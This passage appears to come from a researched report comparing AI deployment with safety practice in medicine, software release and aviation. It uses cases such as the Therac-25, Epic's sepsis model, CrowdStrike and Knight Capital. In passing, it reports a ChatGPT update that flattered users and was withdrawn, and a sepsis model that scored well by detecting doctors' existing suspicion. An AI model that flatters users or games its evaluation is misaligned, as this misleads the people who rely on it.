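The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto reports that the company plans to keep testing on freeways in the meantime, with a trained specialist in each car. That should protect road crews better than the summer's software update did, but Waymo will again have to work out, for every uneventful mile, whether the car would have been safe without the specialist.

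## What do medical devices show about moving from test results to patients?

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that reused software from earlier models, where it had hurt nobody. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven in American and Canadian hospitals. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died from the effects. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the causes from lawsuits and government files.

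### How the older machines hid the fault

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over a safe area. For deeper tumours, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a target that converted it to X-rays, which a filter then weakened and evened out. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received a huge overdose.

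Two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, were based on models that worked without a computer. Their makers added a computer for convenience but kept the *interlocks*, which are circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if anything is out of place. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it reused software from both machines but left out many of the interlocks and relied on the software instead.

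In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The software was setting the machine's magnets during that time, and because of a programming error it checked for corrections only at the start. The program moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam set for X-rays, and nothing checked that the two matched. The machine fired, then displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

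The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months after the treatment. Three weeks after the accident, the same operator made the same correction while treating another man, who died within a month.

The hospital had treated more than 500 patients on the machine before the first of these accidents. By the rule of three, that record rules out only accident rates above about one in 170 patients. It also became less relevant as operators gained experience, because only a fast typist could trigger the fault. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce the fault until the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, told him how quickly to type.

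The Therac-20 contained the same fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew up to three times a week when a new class of students began using the machine, and then hardly at all for months. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of editing the screen were triggering the error, but the interlocks had stopped the beam every time.

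The Therac-20's clean record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, much as a supervised car's crash record reflects the software and the driver. More years of safe treatment would not have shown how the software behaved alone. The blown fuses could have shown this, but nobody investigated them the way Waymo later investigated its operators' interventions. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently didn't know that the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared code.

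### Fixing the wrong thing

AECL had already tried to fix the Therac-25 once. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem but suspected a faulty switch on the turntable. AECL redesigned the switch system and told hospitals that the change had made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably software. The company's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion.

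A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. During setup, the program repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator pressed a button at one of those moments. AECL could easily fix this by giving the counter a fixed value, but repairing the Tyler fault had not revealed the problem.

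The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, eventually required more than software repairs. AECL's final plan, in July 1987, included a circuit that shuts off the beam after one abnormal pulse, whatever the software is doing, and a separate sensor for the turntable. An FDA official, Ed Miller, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. Such features offer much stronger protection than fixing all the known faults, because they don't depend on finding the faults first. The industry has only partly learned this lesson. Leveson observed 30 years later, in *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

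### Injuries that looked like illness

Five patients had received overdoses before anyone identified a software fault, although only eleven Therac-25 machines were in use and the injuries were severe. One reason is that clinicians expect sick people to have symptoms. The first victim, in Marietta, Georgia, said at once that the machine had burned her. Her cancer specialist attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction, and the hospital kept treating her with the machine. In Yakima, a woman developed striped burns in December 1985. The staff suspected her heating pad and X-rayed it to compare its wires with the stripes, then recorded the cause as unknown. They later said they had dismissed the machine as the cause partly because of AECL's claim about the five orders of magnitude.

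The hospitals also couldn't compare their cases. AECL told Yakima in February 1986 that there had apparently been no similar injuries, and it told Tyler much the same a month later, though it knew about the Hamilton injury. American law at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A government study found that the FDA heard about less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures that occurred in hospitals. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990, but doctors still won't report an injury that they mistake for a symptom of illness.

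A burn from a wrong dose appears within days, but when a device gives wrong information, the harm may take months or years to emerge, and by then the patient may have seen many doctors. The harm is also harder to attribute, because some patients deteriorate even when their care is correct.

### A sepsis model that learned from doctors

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplied record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, released a model that continually scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*.

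The usual measure of such a model is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83%. In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the model against 38,455 stays in their hospital and got 63%. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

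University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives Singh's explanation of the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A model can do well on such a test by detecting that a doctor is already worried, which doesn't help the patient. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

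Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But a hospital that bought the model to catch cases its doctors were missing needed Singh's definition. More data based on Epic's definition would have made the results more precise without showing how well the model caught those cases.

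Later work found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). Its warnings were therefore less reliable in the hospitals that needed them more.

Epic's second version, released in 2022, addressed several of the criticisms and lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It scored between 82% and 92%, against 65% to 84% for the original on the same patients. Outside criticism had led to a better product, which is how iteration should work, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

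The second version still raises many false alarms. If Michigan's hospital sets it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, then among 1,000 patients it will flag 25 of the roughly 41 who develop sepsis, along with about 163 who don't. To catch 60% of cases, staff had to act on scores of 14 or more in Michigan but 37 or more at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

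Even the improved AUC depends on whether researchers count patients or individual predictions. Most researchers take the highest score each patient reached before sepsis began, but a nurse sees only the current score and has to decide whether to act on it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays both ways. The second version's AUC was 86% by patient and 62% by individual prediction.

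Wong and colleagues acknowledge a deeper problem with their definition of sepsis, which included only patients who had received antibiotics and had fluid samples taken for testing. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient becomes more likely to count as a case that the model predicted, while a case that everyone misses is never counted. The researchers found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new model came into use, which makes a large distortion from the alerts less likely. They did not measure whether fewer patients died.

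### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's eye-screening system had a different weakness. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients but only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away for results that could take ten weeks. Google's system could identify signs of disease with more than 90% accuracy in under ten minutes.

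Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used a Google system. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Slow internet connections delayed the rest. One nurse said that people had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours.

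An earlier accuracy test used Thai patients but could not have revealed the problem, because it left out the kind of images that caused trouble in the clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) analysed 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them *gradable*, meaning clear enough to assess. Using only gradable images is a sensible way to compare software with human readers.

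Rejecting an unclear image is safer than guessing, and Plaut and colleagues' theoretical results support a similar approach, in which a system asks a mentor about unfamiliar cases. Their mentor answers immediately, but a Thai patient with no car might never reach the specialist, and that would not appear as an error in the accuracy figures. Nurses also believed that some of the rejected images showed no disease, so some trips to the specialist were probably unnecessary.

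Google's team began working with local staff on new procedures, such as letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. In a larger study from December 2018 to March 2020, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*). Specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Google has since taken the system to other countries, and says in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that it has screened over 200,000 patients, from cities in the European Union to villages in India. That figure shows that clinics find the system usable, but it doesn't show how many patients with the disease it missed.

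### What recalls can show

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, according to TechTarget. The broadest evidence about how these devices perform after authorisation comes from recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, examined 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them, or about 6%, accounted for 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause, followed by delays and loss of function. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

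Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. Devices without any clinical validation were also more likely to be recalled. This fits the experience with Epic's model, but it doesn't prove that trials prevent recalls. Companies that run trials may also design more carefully. And a recall requires someone to notice a fault, so a device may have no recalls only because few hospitals use it.

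Like public accounts of chatbot failures, the figures also can't be used to calculate a failure rate per use, because they don't include how many scans or patients the devices had handled. The 6% probably understates the share of devices that will eventually be recalled, since many had been on the market only a short time. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

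Optometry Times (2025) reports that Dai wants regulators either to require proper human studies at the start or to grant approvals that expire unless evidence shows the device works. The second option would suit devices that are hard to test in advance. It would also give their makers a reason to look for failures that patients and doctors don't report.

### A trial where the patients are

A Swedish trial shows what better evidence looks like and how much work it takes to gather. Two radiologists normally read each breast scan in Sweden. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this routine or to screening with AI, which sorted the scans by risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. In the AI group, one radiologist read most scans, and two read those the AI rated highest risk. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing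 AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Both groups had the same *specificity*, 98.5%, so the AI found more cancers without sending more healthy women for further tests. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that earlier results showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers found.

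The trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers found between one screening and the next. These include the tumours that screening missed, which a developer would otherwise struggle to count. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 women in groups of about 53,000. The trial showed that AI was no worse on this measure, within a margin the researchers had set. It did not establish that AI was better, because chance could easily produce a difference of 11.

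By these numbers, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, or 80 more, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some may grow too slowly ever to cause harm, and the trial's results don't yet distinguish the two.

Despite this uncertainty, a Swedish hospital can learn far more from this result than from any consumer record. The researchers tested the AI on ordinary women attending screening, with the radiologists who would use it, and waited to find out who had cancer. A comparison group let them separate the AI's effect from everything else that happens to patients. The full results came out three years after the last woman joined. A hospital could not use them to justify dropping the remaining radiologist, because a radiologist read every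 scan in the trial. Hospitals elsewhere may have different scanners or only one reader to begin with, so they would have to judge how much of the benefit would carry over.

### Similarity and the wellness exemption

American law doesn't require a trial like Sweden's for most AI devices. Their makers use 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The new device may use different technology if this doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* links this route to the gaps in testing, since it generally doesn't require companies to test a device on patients first.

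Clearance by similarity legally allows a new device to rely on the safety record of an older one. It saves companies from repeating expensive trials for every new thermometer, and it works if the new product shares whatever made the old one safe. The Therac-25 reached the American market this way. It did the same job as existing machines and shared code with the Therac-20, but it lacked the interlocks that had kept the Therac-20 safe. Small differences can also add up when each new device is cleared by comparison with the one before it, because nobody has to compare the latest with the first.

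Many consumer products avoid review. In 2016 Congress excluded software intended for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided the software is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The FDA also does not apply its device rules to low-risk wellness products that make similar claims. An app that coaches people to sleep better is exempt, but one that claims to detect sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops, is a medical device.

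The exemption lets developers improve low-risk products quickly, and requiring a clinical trial for a step counter would make little sense. But whether a product is exempt depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Users may ask a sleep coach about chest pain, just as they brought ChatGPT problems that OpenAI had not planned for, and chatbots already give the public medical advice. Makers of exempt products also don't have to report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, as device makers do. If the sleep coach's maker later seeks clearance to detect apnoea, it may have millions of users but no systematic record of when the product failed them.

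### Approving changes in advance

A maker that wants to change a cleared device in a way that could significantly affect its safety normally has to apply again. This is awkward for AI devices, which developers can improve by retraining them every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to approve *predetermined change control plans*. In the plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The agency finalised guidance on such plans for AI devices at the end of 2024.

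This reverses the usual order of iterative deployment, since the maker has to decide what it may change, and what would count as success, before it sees what goes wrong. Such a plan suits predictable improvements, such as tuning a sepsis model for each hospital or adapting a scan reader to a new camera, but an unforeseen failure may need a fix that the plan doesn't cover.

Small declines can add up if each update is tested only against the previous version. Suppose a plan allows a scan reader's cancer detection rate to fall by up to two percentage points with each update, to allow for chance. After five updates, a device that began by detecting 80% of cancers could be detecting only 70%, having passed every test. The maker can prevent this by comparing each version with the one the FDA originally reviewed. Similarly, when a competitor claims that its product is equivalent to a device with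 a plan, the law has the FDA compare it with the version from before the planned changes. A maker also needs some test cases that it never uses for training or tuning, as Millidge proposed.

A plan doesn't make updates safe if its tests measure the wrong thing. If Epic had scored each update against its original definition of sepsis, it could have approved models that got better and better at detecting when doctors suspected sepsis. Google could have improved its accuracy on clear images for years without helping nurses who took images in dark rooms. Makers can use these plans safely when their test cases come from the places where patients receive care, and when someone establishes the right answers independently of the device. The Swedish trial met both conditions, but no company could repeat a trial that long for every update, so most updates will have to rely on quicker tests that measure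 patients' health only indirectly.

Slow approval can also kill patients. In June 1986, after the Tyler accidents, AECL proposed fixes that included a circuit to shut off the beam independently of the software. The company's quality assurance manager later said that the planned changes would have prevented the second Yakima accident, which happened seven months later, but AECL had not yet installed them. Much of the delay arose because the FDA kept asking for a documented test plan that AECL didn't have. The agency also had to insist that the company repeat rigorous tests after every future software change. Today, a company seeking a change control plan has to decide how it will test its changes before it makes the first one.

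## Which software release habits survive when errors cannot be undone?

Companies that run large websites change their software far more often than medical device makers do. These web companies expect some changes to go wrong, and concentrate on noticing problems quickly and undoing the damage. OpenAI worked this way when it tested, released and then withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users. AI developers are likely to bring the same habits to hospitals.

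### How web companies release changes

Google has published a detailed account of its method, site reliability engineering (SRE). In *Tenets of SRE*, Treynor Sloss (2017) attributes about 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so much of the method concerns how to make changes.

In a staged rollout, engineers first release the new version to a small group, called the canary. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a version that fails 20% of the requests it handles causes only 1% of all requests to fail if it gets 5% of the traffic. Engineers also compare the canary with the users who still have the old version, as in an A/B test. Automatic monitoring tracks signs of trouble, such as error messages and slow responses, and alerts a person only when someone needs to act. If the canary does worse, engineers roll back the new version before looking for the cause. They then hold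 a *blameless review*, in which they assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for ways to improve the system instead of someone to punish.

An *error budget* limits how much risk a team may take. The team chooses a target, such as a service that works 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1%, about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, is its budget for failure. The team can keep launching features until the budget is used up. After that, it makes only urgent fixes until the service has run reliably enough to regain some of the budget or a new month begins. Treynor Sloss argues that 100% is the wrong target for almost everything, because users' own laptops and Wi-Fi fail too often for them to tell 100% from 99.999%. He names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions.

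Each habit relies on something that is usually true of websites but often false in medicine.

| Habit | What it relies on | A medical case where that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | Faults soon show up in a small group, which can bear the losses | A scan reader misses tumours that nobody finds for months |
| A/B test | Engineers can quickly measure what matters | Patients prefer the version that reassures them wrongly |
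| Automatic monitoring | A computer can recognise a failure | A wrong dose looks just like a right one |
| Rollback | The old version still works, and restoring it ends the harm | The patient has already taken the drug |
| Blameless review | People can discuss their mistakes freely | Staff fear a lawsuit or the loss of their licence |
| Error budget | Failures are small, and one is much like another | An uneventful month doesn't make up for a death |

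Google's *Lessons Learned from Other Industries* compares the company's practices with those of fields such as aviation, nuclear power and eye surgery, where some of its engineers used to work. It acknowledges that Google can use error budgets because most of its products don't put lives directly at risk. If a hospital gave 10,000 doses of medicine a month and adopted a 99.9% target, its budget would allow ten wrong doses.

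### What a small first stage can miss

Suppose that a service has a million sessions a day and gives a new version to 1% of them, or 10,000. If the version has a fault that affects 1 in 100,000 sessions, the chance that the fault appears even once on the first day is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. The team would have to hold the rollout at 1% for 30 days to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault. If it gives everyone the new version after one clean day, the fault will strike about ten times a day.

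Engineers may not notice the fault even after it occurs in the canary. If 1 in 1,000 of the canary's 10,000 daily sessions fails for other reasons, there will be about ten failures a day, and the fault will add one more every ten days. Engineers who looked only at the number of failures would need about 40 million canary sessions, or 11 years, before the increase was twice the typical random variation. A new error message would help them find the fault much sooner, but a wrong diagnosis doesn't produce one.

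A hospital network could not accept ten deaths while someone works out what is wrong, the way an online shop can accept ten failed sessions a day. If the harm also took six months to appear, the network would have to hold each stage of a rollout for at least six months to detect it. Google points out that a team that releases new versions daily can't keep one canary (a trial release to a small share of users) running for a week, so releasing at that pace doesn't leave enough time to detect slow harms.

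Staging works far better against common, obvious faults. If a fault crashes one machine in ten, a first stage of 100 machines will miss it only about once in 38,000 tries. According to Google Cloud, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large benefit for little effort, but it leaves three-quarters of incidents for other methods to prevent.

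### CrowdStrike's unstaged update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, it released an update that crashed computers around the world. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services.

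CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes a staged rollout that covered only some updates. New versions of the main program went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates that told the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data rather than code, went out without those stages.

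CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch dating from February. A new feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first updates to use the feature accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July updates required a specific value, so the program tried to read the missing input and Windows crashed.

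The company had released four updates for this feature in March and April without trouble, and it cites those successes as one reason it trusted the July update. But none of the earlier updates had used the 21st input, so they provided no evidence about it.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it. The others had crashed and could not simply download a correction. GeekWire reported that the recommended fix was to start each machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file. By 29 July, ten days after the update, CrowdStrike's software was running again on about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines.

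### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC, the American stock-market regulator, explains in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) how the company lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of mistaken trading.

To prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August 2012, Knight began installing new code on its eight order-routing servers on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one server, and no one checked. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

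When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading because it no longer registered when an order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well.

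Knight had received a warning before the market opened. One of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned Power Peg, but staff did not generally review such messages. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises against emailed alerts because people eventually ignore them.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the live market. It made changes to prevent that exact mistake but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Waymo's disputed school-bus fix raises the same doubt about whether correcting one cause of a dangerous behaviour is enough.

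### Neglected habits or unsuitable ones?

Both companies suffered correlated failures. CrowdStrike sent the same fault to millions of machines, and Knight's attempted repair spread a fault from one server to eight. One reading is that they neglected habits that would have worked. Google tells engineers to release configuration changes in stages, as well as code changes. If CrowdStrike had first sent its update to a few hundred machines, their crashes would almost certainly have stopped the rollout. The delay would probably have done little harm, because it was a routine update to gather data on possible new forms of attack. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and given customers more control over them. The SEC found that a simple double-check of Knight's servers could have prevented its loss.

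The habits may also have been unsuited to the work. A security company's customers remain exposed to a new attack until an update reaches them, so the company always has a reason to hurry. Google's rule about stages applies only to non-emergency changes, and a security company can regard many of its updates as urgent.

Rollback did badly in both cases. CrowdStrike reversed its update promptly, but this didn't restart the machines that had crashed. Knight rolled back before it had found the cause, as Google recommends, and this made its losses worse. The old version was no longer safe because incoming orders now used the old Power Peg setting to mean something else. Knight's staged installation could not have helped either. The new kind of order didn't arrive until 1 August, so the earlier stages never tested the code on the orders it was written to handle.

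An error budget would have been the wrong measure for Knight's failure, because it counts minutes and a trading system can do enormous damage in each one. Knight's bad trading lasted only about two minutes longer than the monthly outage that a 99.9% target allows.

Neglect explains how the two faults were released better than it explains why they were so hard to reverse. But neglect is also easy to blame after an accident, because investigators can nearly always find a check that would have caught the fault. If capable companies skip such checks under ordinary commercial pressure, a hospital shouldn't assume its AI supplier will keep doing them.

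Knight most needed a hard limit on what its software could do. The account that absorbed the mistaken trades had a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account passed it. In the SEC (2013) announcement of Knight's $12 million penalty, enforcement official Daniel Hawke said that firms must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. An automatic cut-off lowers ρ, the most harm that one decision can do in Christiano's bound, and it works even if nobody foresaw the fault. However, the system must be able to stop safely. A former trading engineer told Google, in effect, that a firm that isn't trading "isn't losing money". A ventilator can't protect its patient by shutting down.

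### Doing the work before release

Aviation engineers can't test flight software by releasing it to 1% of passengers, so they do most of the checking before anyone flies with it. The main standard for airliner software is DO-178C. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, recognises the standard in *AC 20-115D*, which describes it as containing objectives, activities that can meet them, and evidence that the developer has met them.

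DO-178C ties the amount of work to the harm that a failure could do. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?* explains that engineers first assess the safety of the whole system, then assign each piece of software to one of five levels according to the consequences if it fails. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Each level has its own objectives, and some of them require that someone other than the person who did the work check it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, only the exact version that engineers have fully tested and verified may fly. Knight broke all these principles when it put an untested function on a live server, in a system that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and had nobody check the installation.

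Thorough verification slows releases. Google prefers small, frequent releases because engineers can more easily find and undo a fault in a small change. A developer that must verify every version thoroughly has reason to release fewer versions, each with more changes. One engineer told Google that in his former job with a defence contractor, a new system commonly took a year to design and three weeks to program. Slow releases can also cause harm, as the last Therac-25 accident showed.

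AI developers could adopt some of this directly. They could put more work into a model that suggests drug doses than into one that books appointments, have someone independent check it, and allow only the tested version to be used. But they can't review a language model line by line, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody wrote. An engineer can thoroughly verify the ordinary software around the model, though, such as a program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum.

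Even a rigorous standard can't protect people if someone misjudges which evidence counts. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount in *Unsafe at any AUC* how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version had key differences, which pilots didn't know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

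Google has moved partway towards this kind of advance analysis. Its engineers wrote in an article for USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists, that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must never happen and therefore have an error budget of zero. To prevent them, Google has adopted a method developed by Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25. Engineers look for *hazard states*, conditions in which further bad luck would cause an accident, and try to get the system out of them before one happens.

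In 2021, for example, a Google tool received a wrong reading and scheduled a cut to the computing resources of a critical service. It held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone. The system remained in a hazard state, unnoticed, until the cut took effect and caused a major outage. Google says that its analyses, each taking a few weeks of an engineer's time, have uncovered hundreds of such scenarios before they caused outages. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on safety engineering that goes "beyond reacting to failure".

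Google has also adapted the staged rollout for AI agents that help run its systems. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes widening an agent's authority instead of its number of users. The agent first only investigates, then acts with a person's approval, and later acts alone on well-defined tasks. It can rehearse an action to predict the effects, and its tools must be unable to bring down the whole service, no matter who gives the order. This staging suits irreversible work better because it limits the damage from an error nobody has noticed yet.

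### How small errors become the standard

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing seven astronauts, because a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time, so they came to regard the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

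Shuttles had completed 24 missions before Challenger's final launch. By the rule of three, 24 successes exclude only failure rates above about one in eight. Kroll and colleagues stress that some people at NASA and its contractors knew about the risk, but organisational, economic and political pressures obscured it.

An error budget partly protects against this drift, because a team sets its limit in advance and has to stop releasing changes when it reaches that limit. NASA, by contrast, relaxed its standard for acceptable damage as the flights went on. But people working under a budget also learn to expect failure. Treynor Sloss writes that under this system an outage is "no longer a 'bad' thing" but a normal part of innovation. That attitude probably helps web engineers be honest about their mistakes. In an intensive care unit, it could lead staff to stop investigating errors as long as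 the monthly total stayed within the target.

AI may make the drift harder to notice. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that many AI errors look so plausible that workplaces get used to them before anyone recognises a hazard. People rely on a system more with each satisfactory answer, and severe failures may be too rare to correct this. They offer this as a perspective and did not measure how often it happens, but their argument fits the case of the lawyers who knew about invented citations and still stopped checking.

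### Learning from near misses

Near-miss reporting is the safety habit that people most often recommend for AI. In Britain, the CHIRP programme lets aviation and maritime workers report near misses confidentially, then publishes its analyses in newsletters for the whole industry. Chemical and manufacturing companies also investigate events such as a worker jumping clear of a splash, because the next worker may not move in time.

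Near misses are valuable in high-stakes work because they provide feedback without the harm. Suppose an AI suggests 100 wrong doses and nurses catch 99 of them. If the hospital records the catches as well as the injuries, it learns about all 100 errors instead of one. It could then find a dangerous pattern long before it had seen enough injuries to recognise one. Recording near misses doesn't depend on errors being reversible, so it is a better candidate for transfer than rollback or the error budget.

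Reporting depends on someone noticing the error. Nurses can report a dose that looks wrong, but nobody reports a missed tumour on a scan that everyone believes is healthy. The reports may therefore overrepresent obvious mistakes and mislead the developer. The Therac-20's blown fuses and Knight's 97 emails were near misses or similar warnings, but they prevented nothing because no one followed them up.

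People must also feel safe reporting errors. Web engineers can be frank in a blameless review partly because their mistakes seldom injure anyone. A company facing lawsuits over deaths has reason to write less down, and a nurse may fear for her job. CHIRP deals with this by keeping reports confidential and operating outside any one employer. An AI developer's internal incident reviews don't offer the same protection, and they don't warn competitors whose models may have the same fault.

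### When safety practices become rituals

Some people who work on AI safety accept the case for reporting near misses but doubt that much else from aviation or medicine will fit AI research. A checklist works when people understand a job well enough to list its steps, as pilots do before take-off, but researchers training a new kind of model may not know which step is dangerous. If managers impose a burdensome procedure that doesn't suit the work, staff will skip parts of it, find that nothing happens, and conclude that safety rules are optional. The procedure would then cause the normalisation of deviance it was meant to prevent. The sceptics also question whether hospitals are good models, since a hospital can nearly eliminate a few easily counted errors while many others remain common.

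Kroll and colleagues argue that AI is not too new for established safety science to apply. Accidents in many industries have come from rushed work, bad incentives and managers who don't want to hear bad news, and AI companies can have all of these problems. They recommend senior safety roles, serious study of near misses, and rewards for sceptics who look for what could go wrong. They also worry that safety work can become ritual, and criticise AI audits and paperwork that nobody has shown to make anyone safer.

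The sceptics' argument is more convincing about research than about everyday use. Nobody can write a complete checklist for training a model unlike any before it. A hospital using a finished model to review prescriptions knows much more about what can go wrong, such as a tenfold overdose or a missed allergy, and can design checks for those errors.

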